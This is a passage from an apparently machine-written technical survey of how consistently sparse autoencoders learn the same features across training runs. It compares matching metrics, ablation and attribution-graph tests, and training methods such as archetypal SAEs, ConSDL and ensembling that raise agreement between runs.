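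Two runs can disagree about the coefficients even if they learn the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, whenever a continuous encoder uses at most k features, another encoder reconstructs the data equally accurately but activates different features on some inputs. For such a dictionary, training the encoder better wouldn't determine which features are really present.

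### One description among many, or a fault to remove

Researchers disagree about what instability means for the idea of a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a practical way of dividing up the activations, not necessarily the only one. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for this view. Each type of SAE builds in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, and these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can find. Bhalla and colleagues give an example in which TopK SAEs divide the space around the days of the week by angle, while ReLU SAEs divide it with flat boundaries.

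Song and colleagues take the opposite view: since some SAEs already agree well, researchers should not accept instability as inevitable. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for high-stakes uses such as the oversight of AI systems. The two views lead to different predictions:

| Question | If many descriptions are equally good | If training is at fault |
|---|---|---|
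| Do runs that disagree fit the data equally well? | Yes | Often not |
| Does agreement keep rising with better training? | It levels off below 1, unless the method adds a preference of its own | It approaches 1 |
| Do subspaces or groups recur when single features don't? | Yes | Not reliably, since a failed run can miss a whole region |
| Do different methods that are each stable find the same features? | Not necessarily | Yes |

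The evidence is mixed on whether better training would make runs agree. On GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off above zero with longer training, which favours the view that some choices are arbitrary. But the test used only one type of SAE with a fixed objective, and another method might do better. The artificial data of Choi and colleagues show that training can be at fault, since ordinary SAEs missed a unique dictionary that a better method found. But those data were sparse sums of random directions, which nearly meet the conditions for a unique dictionary, so they can't show what happens when several dictionaries fit equally well. On real activations from four models, the average cosine similarity between runs with the new method was 0.84.

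Low agreement between runs can mean that they found different valid dictionaries or that training failed. In the SAEs that Patil and colleagues trained on networks for physics equations, matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. They conclude that the runs found different but equally valid descriptions. That may be right, but Choi and colleagues' failed Pythia-160M runs had a similar average, and most of the features in those runs were dead. Before calling two dictionaries equally valid, researchers need to check that both fit the data well and, ideally, that they span similar subspaces.

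High agreement between runs can also be misleading. In the circle example, requiring one direction to point to 0 degrees would make every run return the same dictionary, but that would not be evidence that 0 degrees is special to the network. It would therefore be useful to compare two stable methods with different built-in preferences. If both found the same features, those features would be much less likely to be a product of either method's rules.

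Stable features seem to reflect something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. If stability came only from the SAE's inductive biases, many features should have remained stable. Each view may therefore be right about different features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the 80 free directions have a single good solution that training can find, while the 20 directions in the plane remain ambiguous as long as the SAE's objective doesn't favor them over alternatives.

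## Whether matched features do the same work

Researchers usually want a feature's direction so that they can describe the feature in words, remove it to change what the network does, or trace a circuit through it. A match between two runs helps them only if the description or the effect carries over, and a high cosine similarity between the two directions does not guarantee either.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows how matched features can differ in their effects, using a toy model whose true features are known. One learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature it matched. The first version of the steering program pushed activations along the learned direction as if it pointed the same way as the true feature. The model's last step clipped the result, so the measured effect was exactly zero. PW-MCC ignores signs, so it would count such a pair as a good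 match.

### Comparing descriptions

When a language model rated the descriptions of matched features for Song and colleagues, pairs with closer directions got higher ratings. The full results, on the scale from 1 to 10, come from 20 sampled pairs in each range:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs in this range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
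| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The average rating rises from each range to the next, but the top range is very wide. Pairs near 1 could account for most of its high average, and pairs near 0.6 might rate little higher than those just below. The usual threshold of 0.7 falls inside this range, so the ratings can't show whether it is sensible.

A language-model judge can establish that two descriptions mean similar things, but not that either is correct. It may give two vague descriptions a high rating even though the features have little in common, or give two accurate ones, such as "adverbs of frequency" and "the word 'often'", a low rating because one is more specific. Descriptions also tend to be based on the texts that activate a feature most, so the judge may miss differences between weaker activations.

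The judge's ratings would be easier to interpret if we knew how it rates two separately written descriptions of the same feature. If such pairs averaged 8.5, a rating of 8.28 would be nearly perfect. A stricter test would use the description from one run to predict when the matched feature in the other run fires. Song and colleagues say their ratings are only a partial proxy for usefulness in tasks such as steering, and warn that consistent features can still have plausible but unfaithful explanations.

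### Removing a feature and its match

Li compares effects directly, using two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each divides an image into patches and computes a vector for every patch in every layer. The test has four steps:

1. Train two ReLU SAEs on the same layer from different seeds, and match their features one-to-one by decoder cosine.
2. Subtract one feature's contribution from every vector in the layer, run the later layers, and record the change δ in the network's output.
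3. Go back to the original activations, subtract the matched feature's contribution instead, and record the change δ′.
4. Compare the two changes on 500 images that the SAEs did not see in training.

The output error is

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the images. The error is 0 if both removals change the output identically, and 1 if the second removal does nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. A match whose removal has the right effect at half strength would just pass.

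Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, chose 128 features from each SAE, and tested every chosen feature against its match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a strong match has both a decoder cosine and an encoder cosine above 0.7.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Active features per patch | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass | Features that pass with all four matches |
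|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 89% | 58% |

No pair outside the strong matches passed. In these SAEs, a pair therefore seems to need two high cosines to pass, but they are not sufficient, since between 11% and 41% of the strong matches failed. The limit of 0.25 affects the pass rates less than the setting does. With a limit of 0.5, the rates would be 16%, 46% and 75%.

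While designing the test, Li used a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Each of the other settings differs from this one in one way. Using SigLIP instead of DINOv2 left the rate almost the same, halving the number of features raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. Most of the failures at layer 6 were already visible in the weights, since only 512 of the 2,560 pairs there were strong matches. An edit at layer 6 also goes through more of the network before reaching the output, which could magnify small differences.

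Some features pass far more reliably than others. If every match at layer 6 had an independent 12% chance of passing, about 0.02% of features would pass with all four matches, but 8% did. On most of the SAEs, the features that passed with all four reconstructed more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size. This is consistent with the finding that unstable features contribute little on GPT-2.

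The controls show that pairs don't pass easily. When the second SAE had frozen random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the partners, none of 1,536 pairs passed in any setting. In two of the settings, he also trained SAEs on random noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. In the copies that keep every decoder direction but move the encoder rows, all the pairs failed even though their decoder cosine was exactly 1.

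A feature might fail because the second SAE splits it into several narrower ones. To check this, Li found the weighted sum of all the second SAE's features that best reproduced the first feature's contribution, and removed that sum instead. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the setting with the highest rate. Clean splits therefore probably did not cause most of the failures, since adding the parts back together should have fixed many more of them.

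A pair of features can pass this test even if removing them has different effects on a few images, because the error is summed over all the images. That could matter for steering, since *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effects of steering varied with the prompt and were sometimes the opposite of what researchers intended. Removal can also understate a feature's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of assistant personas in language models, steers in both directions instead of removing features, because other features may carry the same information and the model can recover it from other tokens. Li prefers removal because, unlike steering, it has no strength to tune.

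### Predicting the effect from the layer

Li can predict most of the failures without running the rest of the network. He uses the error between the two features' contributions to the layer, 1 + r² − 2rcρ, which depends on the decoder cosine c, the activation similarity ρ and the relative size r of the coefficients. Consider a hypothetical pair with very similar directions but poor agreement in activation, with c = 0.95, ρ = 0.4 and r = 1:

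1 + 1² − 2 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 1.24

Removing this match is worse than leaving the layer unchanged, which would give an error of 1. On some patches, removing the match takes away something the first feature did not add, and on others it fails to take away what the first feature did add.

Changing the strength of the second feature can't bring the layer error below about 0.86 here. For any c and ρ, the best value of r is cρ, which gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². For a layer error of 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if the two features always fire together. A threshold of 0.7 may be reasonable for finding related features, but it is much too loose for finding interchangeable ones.

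Li reached a similar figure from data by fitting the cosine thresholds that best predicted which pairs would pass. They were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Predictions from these thresholds were wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 pairs, and at layer 6 this check took about a hundredth of the time of the full test.

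The layer error can still miss differences that arise later. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and it kept failing on new images. The two removals were almost equally large, so the errors imply that the cosine between their effects fell from about 0.92 at the edited layer to 0.79 at the output. This drop occurred across only one more layer and a final normalization. If the effect of an edit matters, researchers need to measure it at the output.

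### Tracing circuits through two dictionaries

An attribution graph estimates how features in one layer influence features in the next. Each entry in the graph is the derivative of a later feature's score, meaning its value before the SAE sets most values to zero, with respect to an earlier feature's coefficient. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the whole graph as

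W = E J D

D contains the earlier SAE's decoder directions, E contains the later SAE's encoder rows, and J contains the network's derivatives from one layer to the next. J is the same for SAEs trained from different seeds, so their graphs can differ only because of the dictionaries.

People usually look only at the part of the graph that involves active features, and the cutoff in a TopK SAE makes that part sensitive to near-ties. Suppose that two runs learn the same three features, that k is 2, and that the scores on one token are these invented values:

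| Feature | Score in run A | Score in run B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Q | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| R | 2.99 | 3.01 |

Run A's graph contains P and Q, and run B's contains P and R. No score differs by more than 0.04, but Q has a coefficient of 3.02 in one run and 0 in the other.

Real TopK SAEs often have such near-ties. In five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients, compared with 5% for a pair of ReLU SAEs. A ReLU feature's coefficient rises gradually from zero, so it changes little when the feature crosses the threshold.

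To compare graphs across seeds, Li trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 32 on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, using six seeds. He then approximated each decoder direction in run A by a non-negative combination of a few directions from run B, and did the same for the encoder rows:

D_A ≈ D_B M and E_A ≈ N E_B

Most entries of M and N are zero. If both approximations were exact, run A's graph would be N W_B M, so it could be computed from run B's graph. One-to-one matching is the special case in which every combination contains at most one feature. The score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the graph's squared size, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0.

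| Part of run A's graph | How run B's features are used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | One partner for each feature | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | Sparse combinations | 0.57 |
| Active features only | Sparse combinations of any features | 0.85 |
| Active features only | Sparse combinations, keeping only run B's active features | 0.47 |

Sparse combinations recover far more of the graph than single partners do. This fits the finding that only 20% of decoder directions could be approximated well enough by a single direction from the other run. Combinations have more freedom than single partners, however, so the comparison needs some caution. With no limit on their size, they could reproduce any graph exactly if run B's directions and encoder rows each span the activation space. The result is still informative because the combinations are sparse and beat random combinations of the same sparsity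 for every pair of runs.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes from features that run A's combinations depend on but that are inactive in run B. Two runs with the same initial weights but a different data order lost nearly as much (0.34 instead of 0.38). Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. The missing features are therefore concentrated near the cutoff, but a tenth is still about 1,600 features per SAE, fifty times the 32 active ones, and a graph of that size is too large to read by eye.

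Differences near the cutoff may affect the graph more than the network's output. In a test of whether Pythia-70M chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject, features that became active after an intervention accounted for only about 8% of the change in the model's preference. The test covered one task and one pair of SAEs, but it suggests that two graphs could contain quite different features and still describe much the same behaviour.

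### Drawing the examples again

Circuits also depend on the texts researchers use to find them. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) steers language models with features from several layers. The method links two features in neighbouring SAEs if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are at least slightly aligned. It keeps the 30 links most specific to prompts that show a behaviour, such as toxicity, compared with a contrasting set. At each layer, it averages the directions of the linked features into one steering vector.

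They redrew both sets of prompts with two seeds and compared the circuits. They used the same public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B each time, so the test measures how much the circuits depend on the examples, not on the SAE's seed. In the table, overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number in either circuit.

| Compared between the two draws | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of links | 0.77 | 0.58 |
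| Overlap of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Each circuit has 30 links, so the first row means that the two draws share 26 links for toxicity and 22 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The effect on behaviour was also similar in both draws. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that averaging makes the vector insensitive to exactly which links the program selects.

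Overlap and cosine are on different scales, though, which exaggerates the contrast. An overlap of 0.86 means that two circuits of equal size share 93% of their features. If all the feature directions are at right angles to each other, the averages for the two circuits have a cosine of 0.93. The toxicity vectors were therefore no more stable than the features in them. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives 0.77, well below the observed 0.97, so the features that differed between the two circuits probably pointed in similar directions.

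The vectors were less stable when the researchers changed only the contrasting prompts. For sycophancy, a new set from the same source produced a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the original, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. For toxicity, replacing the contrasting prompts with unrelated web text left almost none of the original links (an overlap of 0.07), but the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the original and kept about 70% of its effect.

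### Which levels repeated best

These studies measure agreement on different scales, so comparisons within a single study are safest. The ablation experiment allows a comparison between features' descriptions and their effects. Li named a feature after a type of object if at least half of the feature's total activation fell within outlines of that object in the images. Fewer than one feature in ten got a name, too few for the comparison he had planned. But among the pairs in which both features had a name, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed the output test and in 29 of the 30 that failed. Evidently, two features can fit the same broad description and still have different effects when removed.

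Broad descriptions repeated better than the effects of single features, and links between individual features repeated worst. Combining features helped to rebuild a graph or a steering direction, but it fixed few of the failed removals in the vision networks. This may be because the graph method combines directions freely, while a removal also depends on when each feature fires. The experiments used different networks and types of SAE, so this is only a guess.

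Broad descriptions are also more likely to match by chance. If many features in a dictionary respond to people, two unrelated ones could easily share the name "person". Agreement on names is stronger evidence that two features match if unrelated features from the same two dictionaries rarely share a name.

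## Training methods that raise agreement between runs

Researchers can make sparse autoencoder (SAE) runs agree more by giving them the same initialization, constraining what they can learn, replacing the encoder with a slower search, or combining features from several runs. All of these methods have raised agreement scores. But a score can also rise because the runs started with the same features, or because the method removed most of the features that differed between runs.

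### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can place its features anywhere in activation space, including directions that no real activation comes near. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, suspected that this freedom makes training unstable, so they built every feature out of real activations:

D = WC

Here each row of D is one feature's direction, and each row of C is a reference point in activation space. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every feature is a weighted average of reference points. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the reference points (4, 0) and (0, 2) give the feature (3, 0.5). Training changes W but not C.

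Ideally, C would contain every activation, but one pass through the training images gives more than 250 million of them. Fel and colleagues reduced these to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. Centres are averages, so they miss the outermost activations, and an SAE limited to mixtures of them reconstructs less well. A relaxed version adds a bounded correction:

D = WC + Λ, with ‖Λᵢ‖ ≤ δ for every feature i

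The correction Λᵢ lets feature i move a distance of at most δ away from its weighted average.

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 features on the vision network DINOv2 and compared four runs of each method after matching their features one-to-one.

| Method | Average cosine between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.895 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 0.839 |
| Convex matrix factorization, an older method | 0.933 | 0.555 |
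| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.893 |

The archetypal SAE seemed as stable as the older method and reconstructed almost as well as a TopK SAE. On collages of four objects, where the task was to find a feature that detects each object, the archetypal SAE's best features were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 82% for TopK.

In *Ablating Archetypes* (June 2026), Brzozowski and Chung argued that the agreement came from a shared starting point. In the published method, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so each feature begins as one of the reference points. Because all runs use the same C, they begin with identical dictionaries. Their encoders and data order differ, but these can affect the dictionary only through training. The TopK SAEs in the comparison did not start from a shared dictionary.

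To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means initialization. They tested it on the example Fel and colleagues supplied, DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the test on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement.

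| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | R², Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When both started from k-means, the ordinary SAE agreed better between runs than the archetypal SAE and also reconstructed better. Brzozowski and Chung got figures identical to the ordinary SAE's by switching off the archetypal SAE's constraint, but this isn't separate evidence because the two models are the same without that constraint.

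### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung use this case to distinguish stability from stabilization. Runs are stable if their final results agree, and they stabilize if they start out different and move towards the same result during training. Two runs that start from the same dictionary and hardly train would be almost perfectly stable, but we would learn nothing about the network from their agreement. Stabilization is better evidence, because something in the data or the training must have brought the runs together.

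A final score can't distinguish the two, so Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between runs every 100 steps. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations. In one condition, each archetypal run began with its own random W and Λ. To save time, they compared each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run instead of matching features one-to-one.

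| SAE | Distance at the start | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | High | About 0.17 |
| Archetypal, random start | About 0.88 | About 0.35 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0 | About 0 |

The archetypal SAE with the shared start had the smallest final distance between runs, but its runs were close together throughout training. From random starts, the archetypal runs moved closer together, but more slowly than the ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung's explanation is that features converge faster when they can move freely to fit the data.

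A plot of the distance between runs can also reveal other problems. If the distance rises from zero, the runs are drifting apart, and longer training may lower their final agreement. If it is still falling at the end, the researcher probably stopped training too early. A curve that levels off well above zero suggests that the runs have converged to different solutions.

The reply covers only one class of images and one layer of one language model, with default settings, and longer training might change the ranking of the methods. Even the best R² on the rabbit pictures was 0.573, far below the 0.89 that Fel and colleagues reported on the full set of images. The two Pythia experiments also gave different results for archetypal runs with a shared start, which stayed at a distance of about zero in one and ended 0.170 apart in the other. The experiments used different training data and distance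 measures, but Brzozowski and Chung don't explain the gap.

The random-start test also used the same reference points, C, in both runs. A more revealing test would compute C for each run from a different sample of the data. If those runs converged, shared reference points could not be the reason.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a response. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the method on text, and Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not get stable enough results. The reply disputes only the claim about stability, so it doesn't affect the collage results. Uncentred data can inflate cosine scores, but Brzozowski and Chung's own correction for this doesn't change the main objection, since the runs share a starting point with or without it.

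A shared initialization should still help a team that retrains an SAE with slightly different settings and wants its old feature labels to carry over. But the team can't also use the resulting agreement between runs as evidence that the features are real.

### Constraints on the weights

Other methods leave the start random and reduce the number of solutions that training can reach. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each feature's encoder row wᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ so that

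wᵢ · dᵢ = 1

To see why, suppose that an activation contains only feature i, with strength s, so that x = s dᵢ. Ignoring the offsets, the encoder gives the feature a coefficient of s(wᵢ · dᵢ). The reconstruction s(wᵢ · dᵢ)dᵢ equals x only if wᵢ · dᵢ = 1. In ordinary SAEs, many features have a dot product near 1, but a sizeable group have one near 0. These features are usually harder to interpret and less likely to have a counterpart in another SAE.

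The program enforces the constraint by training a free vector aᵢ and computing the encoder row from it:

wᵢ = aᵢ + [(1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²] dᵢ

If dᵢ is (1, 0) and aᵢ is (0.2, 0.5), the encoder row becomes (1, 0.5). The correction changes only the part of aᵢ that lies along dᵢ. The encoder can still learn the 0.5, which it may need to cancel the overlap with other features. An older method, weight tying, forces wᵢ to equal dᵢ, so the encoder cannot learn this second component. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, weight tying reduced the number of dead features but made reconstruction worse.

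Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 features on 50 million tokens, using Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed better than ordinary ones at every sparsity level they tried. Dead features fell from about 20% to nearly zero in the smallest ReLU dictionaries. Runs with different seeds were also closer together throughout training, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma. They plot this gain but don't quantify it. Some of it may come from having fewer dead features, since dead features rarely match.

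The method adds no settings to tune and almost no computation. On Gemma, however, ordinary SAEs were slightly better at isolating an unwanted cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, when about 110 or fewer features were active per token.

Nelson and colleagues constrain the dictionary instead. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) is a TopK SAE with two changes. It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one feature can have a positive or negative coefficient and the dictionary doesn't need pairs of opposite directions. It also has a penalty that encourages

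(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for codes z built from features that are active in either of two observed activations. Suppose that two such features have a cosine of 0.9. The code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but the activation it produces has a squared length of only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Large changes in the code then barely change the activation, so two encoders could easily disagree about which feature is present. The penalty makes training move these features apart.

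The reconstruction task can also constrain the dictionary. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once, which rules out dictionaries that work at only one level. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 with 64 active features, the method raised the share of stable features from 52% to 72%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

### Penalizing large weights

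Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the weights to the SAE's loss, which for a TopK SAE becomes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_w(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²)

In their language-model SAEs, every decoder direction has length 1, so ‖D‖² is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. The loss can then fall when features that contribute little to reconstruction shrink to zero.

One experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds and four values of k from 40 to 320. The share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from less than 2% to about 35%. The average cosine similarity with the nearest feature in another run rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

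At k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still alive, so the number of shared features perhaps doubled even though the share rose more than seventeenfold. If about 35% of the live features were shared, that is roughly 600, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty.

Steering also improved, but the raw success rates overstate the gain. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and added each described feature's direction while the network generated text. A judge counted a trial as a success if the text moved towards the description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but all 300 features from the ordinary SAE had a valid description, compared with 185 from the penalized one. If every trial with an undescribed feature counted as a failure, the penalized SAE's rate would be 72 out of 900, or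 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. A TopK SAE with about 1,700 features and no penalty might do just as well, but they did not train one.

### Searching for the coefficients separately

Choi and colleagues replace the encoder altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), came out in October 2026. It starts from the finding that a one-pass encoder estimates coefficients inaccurately, which may push the dictionaries of different runs apart. Each training step has four parts:

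1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search for the best sparse coefficients for each activation, using 30 rounds of an algorithm called FISTA.
2. Keep the features that the search selected and adjust their coefficients without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise leave them too small.
3. For each active feature, find the most similar feature that is active on the same input, and penalize the pair if the two are too similar.
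4. Hold the coefficients fixed and update the dictionary.

The third part prevents the method from learning the same feature many times. In dictionaries of 12,288 features, it reduced the number of duplicates from about 5,600 on CLIP and 3,200 on Pythia-160M to at most one on average. But the average cosine between runs also fell, from 0.85 to 0.78 on CLIP and from 0.84 to 0.81 on Pythia, presumably because duplicates of a common feature are easy to match.

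The main tests covered CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. On average, the cosine between matched features was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average of six other methods and 2% higher than the best of them. The correlation between their coefficients was 0.78, 36% higher than the average and 13% higher than the best. Reconstruction was about as good as with the other methods.

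The comparison is useful because every method used the same data and dictionary sizes and had about the same sparsity. The results are for the largest dictionaries on CLIP. The probing score measures how well a single feature identifies a class of images, on a scale from 0 to 1. MP-SAE chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones missed.

| Method | Average cosine between runs | Correlation of coefficients | Probing score | Training time per activation (microseconds) |
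|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| TopK SAE | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 6.15 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 8.77 |

MP-SAE's dictionaries agree fairly well between runs, but its coefficients agree less than those of any other method here, a combination that Nelson and colleagues proved possible. The iSAE raises both kinds of agreement with almost no extra computation, but its single features identify image classes much less well. That may be because a feature with positive and negative coefficients can represent two different things. With five features instead of one, the iSAE scored 0.50, close to TopK's 0.53.

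ConSDL's main drawback is computation time. In this setting, training takes about ten times as long as for a TopK SAE, and using the finished dictionary takes about 23 times as long because every new activation needs its own search. All four networks are also small, with activations of 768 dimensions, so it isn't known whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

### Combining several runs

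A researcher who already has several SAEs can build a new one from the features that recur, as Gerasimov and colleagues did on GPT-2. They went through the SAEs' features in order and kept a feature only if its cosine similarity with every feature already kept was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared across the source SAEs, built the new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

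The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable features to dominate it. An SAE made from the least frequent features did much worse, even worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

Pooling can add useful features as well as remove unstable ones. A feature that appears in 60% of runs will often be missing from any single run, but a pool of ten runs will almost certainly contain it. In the new dictionary, such features replace those that appeared in only one run.

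The brief training partly undid the selection. In one example, every chosen feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before this training, but some had lower probabilities afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that some less stable directions help with reconstruction. They did not compare two new SAEs built from separate sets of runs, which would be the most direct test of whether pooling gives repeatable results.

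Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine runs without choosing among their features. In naive bagging, they train J SAEs from different initial weights and average the reconstructions:

x̂ = (1/J)(x̂₁ + x̂₂ + … + x̂_J)

Gadgil and colleagues prove that the part of the error caused by variation between runs shrinks to zero as J grows, but errors common to all runs remain. In their other method, boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. In tests on three combinations of language model and SAE type, both kinds of ensemble reconstructed activations better and were more stable than a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble.

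The proof concerns reconstructions, so it doesn't guarantee a stable list of features. An average of four SAEs with 16,384 features each is equivalent to one SAE with 65,536 features, where each feature contributes a quarter of its usual amount. A feature that all four runs found appears four times, and removing it means finding all four copies. Pooling makes the dictionary easier to study by removing these duplicates and keeping it at its original size, but the ensemble keeps every rare feature.

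An ensemble may also look more stable because it offers more candidates for a match. If a feature has an independent 50% chance of appearing in each run, it has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of four. The ensemble therefore covers more features, even though the individual runs are no more reliable.

Both approaches require several training runs. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, a 2024 method that trains SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Because these runs aren't independent, their agreement can't show that separate runs would have found the same features.

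Another approach, which takes less compute, is to predict which features are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a classifier that uses six statistics and can be fitted on one model, then applied to larger models or another model family. This could help a researcher decide which features of a single SAE to trust, but it can't supply the features that other runs would have found.

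### Does agreement come at the expense of coverage?

When a method raises the share of features that recur, the number that recur and the number that disappeared also matter. A dictionary with ten features for common punctuation marks, for example, might be almost identical in every run but of little use. The figures below are approximate. The Pythia rows use the strict matching rule and the CLIP rows require only a decoder cosine above 0.7, so each method can be compared only with the other one on the same network.

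| SAE | Features counted | Share that recur | Number that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, TopK without weight penalty | 16,384 | Under 2% | Under 330 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK with weight penalty | 1,699 | 35% | 600 |
| CLIP, ReLU | 12,288 | 33% | 4,000 |
| CLIP, ConSDL | 12,288 | 73% | 9,000 |

The weight penalty raised the share of recurring features mainly by removing other features. ConSDL more than doubled the number of recurring features in a dictionary of the same size, so discarding features can't explain its gain. Some of the additional features are more specific. For example, a ReLU SAE had one feature for beer-related objects, while ConSDL had separate features for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

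Pooling is harder to judge. The pooled SAE scored higher than an ordinary one on descriptions (0.850 against 0.818) and single-feature probing (0.673 against 0.656). It scored lower on removing a misleading cue from a classifier (0.258 against 0.269) and on changing one concept without affecting others (0.090 against 0.107). The losses are modest, and Gerasimov and colleagues consider the pooled SAE broadly competitive. But these tests use fairly common concepts, so they would probably not reveal the loss of a rare feature.

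Researchers could test directly whether the method loses coverage by starting with rare features that have a clear meaning, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two SAEs. They would collect new texts that contain the concept and check whether any feature, or a small group of features, in the more stable dictionary detects it. If none does, the method has lost coverage, but if several do, it may only have divided the concept differently.

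Researchers can use the recurring features as the main dictionary and keep the rare ones in a separate list, each with its estimated reappearance probability. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour could then search both.

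## How to measure and report stability

A stability score is hard to interpret unless readers know what changed between the runs, what counted as the same answer, and what score chance alone would give. Researchers should settle these points before they compare any runs, because afterwards it is easy to pick a rule that makes the results look stable. The same plan works for all three kinds of search:

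| Decision | Image search | Prompt search | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may vary | Starting image, random shifts | Starting tokens, choice of swaps | Initial weights, data order |
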